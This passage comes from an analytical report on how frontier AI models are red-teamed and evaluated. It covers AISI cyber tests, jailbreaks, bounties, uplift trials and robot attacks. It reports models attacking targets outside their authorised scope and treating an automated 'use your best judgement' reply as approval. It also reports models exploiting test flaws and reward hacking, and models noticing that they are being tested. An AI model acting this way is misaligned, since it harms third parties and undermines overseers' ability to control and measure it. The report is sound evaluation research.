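Instructions with examples succeeded about one and a half times as often as those without, the largest difference in the raw rates. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition of harm may cause the attacking or target model to refuse. When they adjusted for the other features, length was the strongest predictor of success, and short instructions did better than long ones. In the raw rates, long instructions did better.

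The effect of more specific instructions differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. As instructions became more specific, the attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, one of the target models, 13.9% of the broad attacks involving physical harm succeeded, but only about 5% of the more specific ones did, probably because naming a grave danger triggered refusals. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by asking testers to look only for the dangers its safeguards cover best.

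Instructions can shift the average success rate enough to change how two models compare. In the analysis, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these would raise it to about 21% and 20%. But instructions are a poor guide to whether a particular attack will work. The instruction features in the analysis explained only about 6% of the variation in which attacks succeeded, and adding the target model, kind of harm and original template brought this to about 10%.

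The evidence is strongest for specificity, which the researchers varied deliberately. They recorded length, examples and definitions only as these occurred in the rewritten instructions. There were only five original sets of instructions, so the apparent effect of examples could come from something else in the sets that had them. The result for definitions is close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042).

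The researchers repeated the simulations with an unnamed frontier model, once as attacker and once as target, and found the same main patterns. No people took part in any of the attacks, and the researchers do not treat the simulations as a substitute for a human study. A definition of harm that leads an AI agent to refuse might help a person. The practical lesson still applies, because developers now automate much of their red-teaming and a person usually still writes the instructions.

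### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers security test results that AISI published on September 28, 2026. It reports that a pre-release version of the model completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. These results are easy to misread without the test conditions.

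The test ran in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse as three layers of protection against cyber abuse. The 29.2% is therefore evidence about how the model behaves if the classifiers fail or are absent, as they may be in internal use, and not the rate at which the public product attacks anyone. The increase over the older models is more informative than the rate itself.

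AISI also tried stricter instructions, which permitted attacks only on local systems that it had named, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The model often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A reply that refused permission might have led to fewer attacks, so the test partly measured the model's response to that wording. The main limitation AISI named, however, was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

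On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. One of Windows' own protections was also off because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

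Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thought better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes the results as the models' minimum abilities. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. These points can both be true, because the perfect score shows that the model has a serious ability but not how many customers could use it.

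Short deadlines are a particular problem in tests of agents because runs like these can take so long. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. A tester with four days could start many runs at once, but would have time for only about two rounds if each round depended on the results of the last.

Internet access is a harder choice. In an evaluation in July 2026, AISI left it on to give the agents what a capable human attacker has. It ran seven models 122 times, again with the classifiers off. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, yet AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had authorised, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", which is correct, but AISI was trying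 to measure ability, not ordinary use. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy. This protected outsiders but took away tools that a real attacker would have.

### OpenAI's advice on test design

To address this dependence on settings, OpenAI's May 2026 playbook recommends that evaluators decide what claim they want to support, then choose a harness to match. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries.

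To estimate what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest credible attack for a defined attacker. A result that is valid for one of these purposes may not be valid for another. For example, a model that does badly in a simple shared harness may be weaker than its rivals in that harness but still be dangerous with better tools.

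OpenAI supports this advice with results from outside evaluators. In one AISI cyber test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. In a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak and built a custom harness that reused it throughout long tasks. Testers who only typed prompts by hand might have found the same weakness but underestimated the harm it could do. AISI did not verify the final configuration of these safeguards.

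A test can overstate ability as well. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to always check samples for such exploits, refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance.

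The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when attempts can be repeated. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, an attacker can expect to spend about $400 per success. An attack with a low success rate can therefore still be affordable for many people.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and parts of its advice reflect this. It asks those evaluating its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This is a reasonable minimum because many customers use Codex, provided that evaluators remain free to use stronger tools. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. That is true, and it gives developers another reason to state the expected attacker's budget beforehand, as Zhang proposes.

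Under the playbook, an evaluation report should state the claim, the tasks, the system and safeguards tested, the methods used to bring out the system's abilities, the checks on validity, and the budget, including attempts and time. This list covers most of the eight facts a reader needs, but not who the testers were. OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators, though none of its items are specific to them. OpenAI's own short account of its GPT-5.6 safeguard tests does not include everything on the list.

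## Is the tested system the one that was released?

Even a well-designed test can examine a system that no customer ever uses. A released product combines a model with filters, account rules and tools, and the developer can change any of these after the test, whether before or after release. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026 after a government institute had defeated them, and the institute could not check whether the fix worked.

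### What can change after a test

The most obvious way the tested system can differ from the released one is by being an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on April 23, reports that SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to 9. These differed slightly from the deployed model, on which SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations. The US institute CAISI, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research each received a checkpoint that OpenAI called "representative", which suggests a close match but not necessarily an identical model. Even a late update can matter a great deal, as the repair of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals showed.

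Safeguards can change even if the model stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful cyber requests. It also uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model to judge the responses and block the riskiest. Staff can also restrict or ban accounts. The settings of all these layers make up a configuration. If OpenAI changes the threshold at which the second model blocks a response, customers get a different product even though the underlying model is the same.

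Developers may also add tools after testing, so that a model tested as a chatbot is released as an agent. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the methods of Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for developers. It recommends testing a model in the form attackers use, as an agent that writes and runs code.

Testing an agent with real tools is risky because it could do damage with them. For one test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of internal coding sessions and built a simulator to imitate the tools' replies. Another model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones and was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the imitation was apparently quite good.

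Several products can also share a name. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about Pro and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computing could matter. Sometimes it does matter. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, barely above GPT-5.4, while Pro scored 39.3%. GPT-5.5 Instant is a separate model with its own card. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* calls the original model "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion. OpenAI's rules for acting against suspicious accounts also vary between its products.

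Developers update models after release without renaming them. OpenAI cautions that the scores it gives for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. An old card may therefore describe a version that OpenAI has since replaced.

### From the last checkpoint to release

Developers do not publish a common schedule for testing. The order below is an interpretation based mainly on OpenAI's releases in 2026.

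| Stage | Who usually tests | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoints | The developer's own staff and automated attackers | Almost everything, including the model's training |
| Near-final checkpoint, in the last three weeks or so | Outside firms, non-profits and government institutes | Refusals, filters and account rules |
| Final configuration, in the last days | The developer, which retries known attacks, and sometimes the outsiders who found a fault | Little, unless a test fails |
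| After release | Bounty hunters, contestants, independent researchers | Anything the developer updates |

Outside testers and government institutes usually start once the model is nearly finished but the safeguards are not. If they started later, they would test something closer to the product but leave the developer less time to fix problems. They also have little capacity to repeat their tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single access point and quickly reach its usage cap.

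People also rely on a model before its public release. OpenAI's staff were using a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 for coding, so a test that finished before the public release may still have finished after internal use began.

OpenAI tries to predict how a released model will behave by testing it on real conversations. It takes users' conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details and has the new model write a new final reply. OpenAI estimated this way that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break its harassment policy. The true rate should be lower because the estimate doesn't account for the filters. OpenAI calls the method experimental, and its results for GPT-5.4 did not fully match that model's real traffic. The method also predicts a model's behavior better for ordinary users than for attackers, who will change their approach once they have the new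 model.

### AISI's six hours with GPT-5.5

AISI tested GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the safeguards meant to prevent people from using it for them. The model solved 90.5% of expert-level cyber tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The simulated network lacked defensive tools that many real networks have.

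These abilities made the safeguards especially important, because OpenAI was about to release the model to the general public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's decision at the time not to release Mythos, a model with similar cyber abilities.

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's card, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but the version it provided to AISI had "a configuration issue", and AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective. OpenAI does not explain in this passage what the issue was, or why it did not wait for AISI to test a corrected version. The first attack took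 six hours, so a few more days might have been enough for another attempt.

OpenAI had other evidence that the repair worked. It had run separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards, and it reports that these confirmed that later configurations were more robust against the jailbreak strategies it had already seen. The safeguards in the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from the campaigns.

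That statement covers only jailbreaks "from these campaigns", and OpenAI does not say whether AISI's jailbreak was among the attacks it retried. It also does not say whether the outside experts looked for new ways past the final configuration or someone just replayed their old attacks. OpenAI may well have blocked AISI's attack too, since it would be strange to make several updates without testing them against the attack that prompted them. But readers have no independent confirmation of this, and OpenAI does not name the outside experts who could provide it.

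The evidence on GPT-5.5's biological safeguards has a similar gap. Persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail, but a classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreak resistance, and it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could bypass the safeguards.

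Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He accepted that the updated safeguards might hold and that monitoring and account bans gave extra protection. But he objected that AISI could not verify the safeguards, and that OpenAI did not have to listen to AISI anyway. His argument is better than the claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, which AISI's result cannot show because OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards.

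SecureBio showed that a second round of testing is possible when it retested the repaired GPT-6.2 Astra seven months later. But its task was easier than AISI's would have been, because SecureBio could repeat a fixed set of requests, while AISI would have had to attack a changed system again.

### Cards that come too early or too late

A system card's date can create a similar mismatch. If the card appears weeks after release, customers have been using the model without seeing the evidence for its safety. If it appears well before release, the developer may change the product before releasing it.

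OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on April 24, a day after publishing it, to add information on safeguards for the API, the service that other companies use to build the model into their own software. The addition matters because safeguards work differently in the API, where OpenAI may not know who the end users are. Business customers can choose to attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole account.

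OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card while only users approved by the White House had access to the model, which gave everyone else time to read it before the general release. But OpenAI was still testing the safeguards. It wrote in the preview edition of the card that this testing would continue during the preview, and in a later edition that it was continuing during deployment. OpenAI reported the same total of GPU hours for the automated search for universal jailbreaks in both editions, so a reader cannot tell how much searching it did between them.

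### Bounties, competitions and open weights

Far more people can attack a model once it is public. A bug bounty organises this work by rewarding outsiders who report faults. OpenAI launched one for GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. It selects researchers from applications and invitations, and they try to solve a series of biology challenges with a single jailbreak strategy. Success would show that a universal jailbreak still existed after deployment, and OpenAI could then work on a fix. But this bounty covers only biology, so it would not show whether AISI's cyber jailbreak still worked.

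Public competitions bring in more people. Gray Swan has run 19 of them since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. In its most recent, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They made 157,308 successful attacks, or 2.8 per 100 messages. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged about 133 successful attacks each. A much smaller competition without these successful participants could have made the same models look far safer.

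The share of messages that broke the model also varied widely, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These percentages look low partly because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the results, counts every message as an attempt. If an attacker breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation, that conversation has a break rate of 10%, even though the attack succeeded.

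Testing after release has an advantage for open-weight models because downloaded copies stay the same, while a developer can change a hosted model at any time. A test of the published weights therefore applies to every unmodified copy. It does not cover retrained copies, and how the model behaves in use also depends on whether the company hosting it adds its own filters.

In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts on six models. A language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so the test does not show how the closed models would respond to someone who kept trying. Scale AI sells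 red-teaming, so it has an interest in showing that models need it.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Most results from bounties and competitions are hard to compare across models. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website, to test new models on the same benchmarks and publish every result. It includes results for 78 models. Its 17 benchmarks cover catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and more general ones, such as privacy and bias.

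The tracker tests models with attacks that people invented in the competitions, under conditions that allow comparison, so it combines elements of red-teaming and benchmarking. But people may have invented those attacks against other models, and a new model's particular weaknesses may not show up until someone searches for them. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

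The scores below are for three models from November 2026. The chemical and biological figures are the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task, and its figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
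| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A patient attacker will make many attempts, and 50 independent attempts with a 1.4% success rate would give about a 51% chance of at least one success. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

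The benchmark for prompt injection already allows 15 attacks, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 2.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with 94.3%. Google did much worse on reward hacking, where its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* interprets these differences as evidence that a model's performance depends heavily on the type of test.

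An overall ranking is also risky because not every model has a result on every benchmark. The chemical and biological benchmarks each cover 54 models, while the reward-hacking benchmark covers 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company also advertises its own safety methods to companies that build open-weight models, which generally do worst on its tracker. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds the public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

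Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, which could have given it an advantage, but Gray Swan published the 94.3% result for Nvidia's model. This is some evidence against favouritism, though not against subtler influence, such as over which risks the benchmarks cover.

### What each kind of testing can do

Testing before release can prevent harm because the developer can still delay the model, restrict access or repair a fault. For open-weight models, it is the last chance to take these steps. Testers usually cannot stop a release, as the GPT-5.5 case shows, so the value of an early warning depends on what the developer does with it. Acting on a serious fault is also expensive for the developer when testers find it two days before a planned launch.

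Testing after release covers the actual product and involves many more attackers, but any fault it finds may already have helped someone cause harm. It can also still miss some of the safeguards. People in Gray Swan's competitions attack models through its platform, so they probably do not risk losing an account with the developer, while a real attacker does and has to avoid suspicion over days or weeks. The best evidence of how well developers detect and ban attackers is their own records of misuse, which outsiders rarely see.

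Even the exact release version, with every safeguard in place, might behave differently in customer use than in testing, because models can detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research found that 22.1% of GPT-5.5 samples included a statement that the task might be a test, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

Testing before and after release works best when the same people do both. SecureBio plans to repeat its GPT-5.5 evaluations on the deployed model, which would show how much the last changes mattered. AISI could likewise have tried its jailbreak on the public product after launch, where the fault in its test version would not have interfered. That would have been too late to delay the release, but it could have shown whether OpenAI's fix stopped the attack.

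## How do laboratory trials and robot tests compare?

Even a jailbreak that works on the released product produces only text or, if the model is an agent, actions on a computer. Two other kinds of test come closer to showing whether anyone could use such output to cause physical harm. Laboratory uplift trials compare people with and without AI help on practical tasks. In robot tests, researchers look for situations in which an embodied model, one that perceives or acts in the physical world, does something dangerous.

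### From a harmful answer to a harmful act

An answer that looks dangerous to a red-teamer may be of little use to an attacker. It may contain a mistake that an expert would notice but a beginner would not, or leave out practical skills that laboratory workers learn by watching each other. It may also be correct but no better than what someone could find in ten minutes with a search engine. A red team that scores only the text could count all of these answers as successful attacks.

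To measure how much a model helps, researchers need a control group of people who attempt the same task with ordinary tools. Suppose 30 of 100 people complete a task with a model's help. If 28 of 100 similar people complete it with a search engine, the model made almost no difference. If only 3 succeed with the search engine, the model made people ten times as likely to succeed. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that one group is unlikely to be much more talented or motivated than the other.

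*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a formula for this comparison, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

In the example, U is about 1.07 in the first case and 10 in the second. The framework also calls for a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a result came from people and the model working together or from people just passing on the model's answer.

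The ratio, U, is infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds, and the framework treats this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, an infinite U can easily occur by chance. If five people each have a 45% chance of success, all five will fail about 5% of the time. The ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from one success in 10,000 to five gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a U of only 2 but adds far more successes. Readers therefore need both success rates as well as the ratio.

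*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also argues that in safety trials, missing a model that helps attackers is worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural science. It recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should test whether the effect is small enough to ignore before they claim that the model is safe.

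### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

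Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. They gave participants goals and an equipped laboratory but no protocols, and they allowed unlimited attempts.

The first group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5, which came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested ability rather than safeguards.

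The trial had several safeguards against bias. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered the trial before it began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered one success threshold after the trial but before they knew the groups, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either one.

The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one completion is no evidence that the models hindered people.

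The group with models did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. This second comparison is less reliable because excluding people who stopped attending partly undoes the random assignment. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

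The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The Forum's members would presumably prefer a finding of little uplift. But Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design, and the blind scoring and registered plan would have made it hard to influence the result.

### What an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 leaves open

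Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI help makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range if the model's assumptions hold.

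If 10% of beginners would succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that 14% would succeed with it, but the figure could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly, made no difference or more than doubled the number who succeeded. The analysis gives a probability of about 86% that they helped at all.

The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than the researchers and forecasters expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that frequent failure in both groups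 reduced the trial's statistical power.

Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be worrying. The interval excludes the fivefold increase that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses as its example, but not a doubling. A government that thinks ten people in the country could build a weapon might reasonably worry if that number rose to twenty. Ideally, researchers would set the threshold for worrying uplift before the trial, for the same reason that developers should describe their expected attacker before a red-team test.

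The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. But they had no collaborators, could not study the tasks at home, and were working for an hourly wage and a bonus. They were also beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much participants benefited, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task, and nobody in the trial had much experience.

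The largest gap is in the models used. The trial ended in August 2025, so its participants used none of the models in the 2026 system cards. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Why strong models gave weak help

The models in the trial had done well on biology benchmarks, some of them better than experts, but this didn't translate into much laboratory success. The participants' records suggest some reasons. Models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells. But in a task that required analysing genetic sequences, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what correct handling looks like. People who used the models more did not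 do better at the cell-growing task.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs had. People are evidently poor judges of how they would have done in the other group. The same doubt applies to the participants in Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 exercise who said they needed the model to finish in time, and that exercise had no control group to show whether they were right.

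### The same generation of models on a screen

Another study from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found much greater uplift. In it, 57 beginners tried to solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had worked without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

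Both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the difference in results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the results and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways. The on-screen study measured accuracy, while the laboratory study measured whether participants completed tasks. Some participants in the on-screen study also had experience evaluating language models, whereas the laboratory participants had a four-hour introduction.

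The on-screen study also has weaknesses. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. The ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, while the 47 with technical backgrounds mostly did one task each, so the overall figure combines results from two study designs. Participants also knew whether they had AI help, as did those in the laboratory.

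The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. By the standards of *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, there was uplift but often no synergy, because a beginner and a model together did not beat the better of the two alone. Many participants would apparently have scored higher by copying the model's answer. A red team that measures what a model can write may therefore overestimate what users achieve with it today, and better indicate what they could achieve once they learn to use it well.

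Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Uplift studies rarely also test safeguards, and this one did so with people who were trying to finish a task rather than break the model.

### Trials behind system cards

Developers' own trials have mostly been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, and no evidence of uplift in a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people. Results from another 2025 laboratory pilot, with two groups of five, favoured the group with AI but were too few to support a conclusion.

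A trial with eight people can detect a huge effect, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence against a moderate one. Even Hong and colleagues, with 153 people, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found inadequate samples, missing control groups, and methods too inconsistent to allow comparison.

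Small trials have nevertheless affected decisions. The same list gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons in its trials, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Acting on such a result is reasonable even if the sample is small, because unnecessary safeguards do little harm compared with a missed danger. Removing safeguards because a small trial showed no uplift would be much less reasonable.

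A developer can also change the conclusion by changing the comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk of Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, as "Limited". In the company's framework, this means that the model does not materially expand the threats that already exist from comparable open-weight models. Hong and colleagues instead compared people who had AI with people who had none.

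There is a good argument for Reflection AI's choice. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. But increases that are small relative to existing models can add up. If each of five successive models gave attackers 1.2 times as much help as the one before, the last would give about 2.5 times as much as the model that preceded the series. A developer that uses other models as its baseline should therefore also report a comparison with no AI at all.

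Automation could change the results of laboratory trials, because a machine can replace some of the hand skills that beginners lack. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of on-screen biology work, including writing code for a liquid-handling robot. All the agents beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran on a real robot and produced DNA with the expected sequences. Three runs are too few to show how reliable this is, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether a beginner could set up the robot. Still, Hong and colleagues' result may not apply to someone with access to such equipment.

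### What red-teaming means for a robot

An embodied model can cause harm without a person carrying out its advice. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that every ability added to such a system also adds ways for it to fail. An attacker can make a face-recognition lock misread a face, but a robot arm that misreads a scene can hit someone. If a robot has memory and software tools, someone could also tamper with its memory and cause it to repeat an unsafe action.

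Refusals are a poor measure of safety in robot tests. A robot may cause harm while following an innocent instruction, so testers have to check whether it understood the scene and acted safely. Some researchers test only understanding by asking a model questions about pictures, while others let the model control a robot arm.

### RedPhys

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) presents a platform for testing models' understanding, with 832 test cases that each contain an image, a question and a correct answer. The cases cover seven areas, including driving, grasping objects and everyday tasks seen from a person's viewpoint. A model might have to predict what a vehicle will do next or judge whether a robot has finished its task.

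The researchers used 12 methods to alter the image or text of every case and gave the altered versions to 13 models, a total of 129,792 evaluations. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered incorrectly. The models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and two Nvidia models trained for physical reasoning.

On average, the methods succeeded between 33.0% and 64.8% of the time. But the models also answered 32.9% of the questions incorrectly in the control, with no attack.

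| Condition | Wrong answers, average of 13 models | Increase over no attack, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 32.9% | – |
| Image changes confined to small areas | 33.0% | 0.1 |
| Simple blend with a misleading image | 44.8% | 11.9 |
| Most effective attack on the image alone | 54.6% | 21.7 |
| Misleading instructions added to the text | 64.8% | 31.9 |

The weakest method had almost no effect, although its "33% attack success rate" sounds serious. Its designers also tried hardest to make their attack physically realistic, by changing only limited parts of the scene. The most effective method requires control over the model's text input, which someone who can only put up a misleading roadside sign would not have. However, Lou and colleagues found that misleading text in an accompanying image raised the error rate to 49.4%.

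Larger models were not reliably safer. In one model family, the largest version answered more questions correctly than the smallest when not attacked, but misleading instructions worked about equally well on both. Training for physical reasoning did not protect the Nvidia models either. One had the highest average attack success rate of all the models, and the other gave wrong answers in 76.8% of cases when given misleading instructions, the highest figure for any combination of model and method. Each of the three defences tested helped against some attacks, but none worked against all.

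None of these tests involved a moving robot. If a car relied on a wrong answer about a picture, it might crash, or another sensor might correct the error in time. The researchers prepared each attack in advance and used it once, without adapting it to the model's response, so the tests are closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming.

### RedVLA

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each test left the instruction unchanged and added one object to an ordinary scene, such as a knife near something the robot had to pick up. A program then tracked the robot's movements and adjusted the object's position up to ten times, stopping if the robot did something unsafe. It was always possible to complete the task safely.

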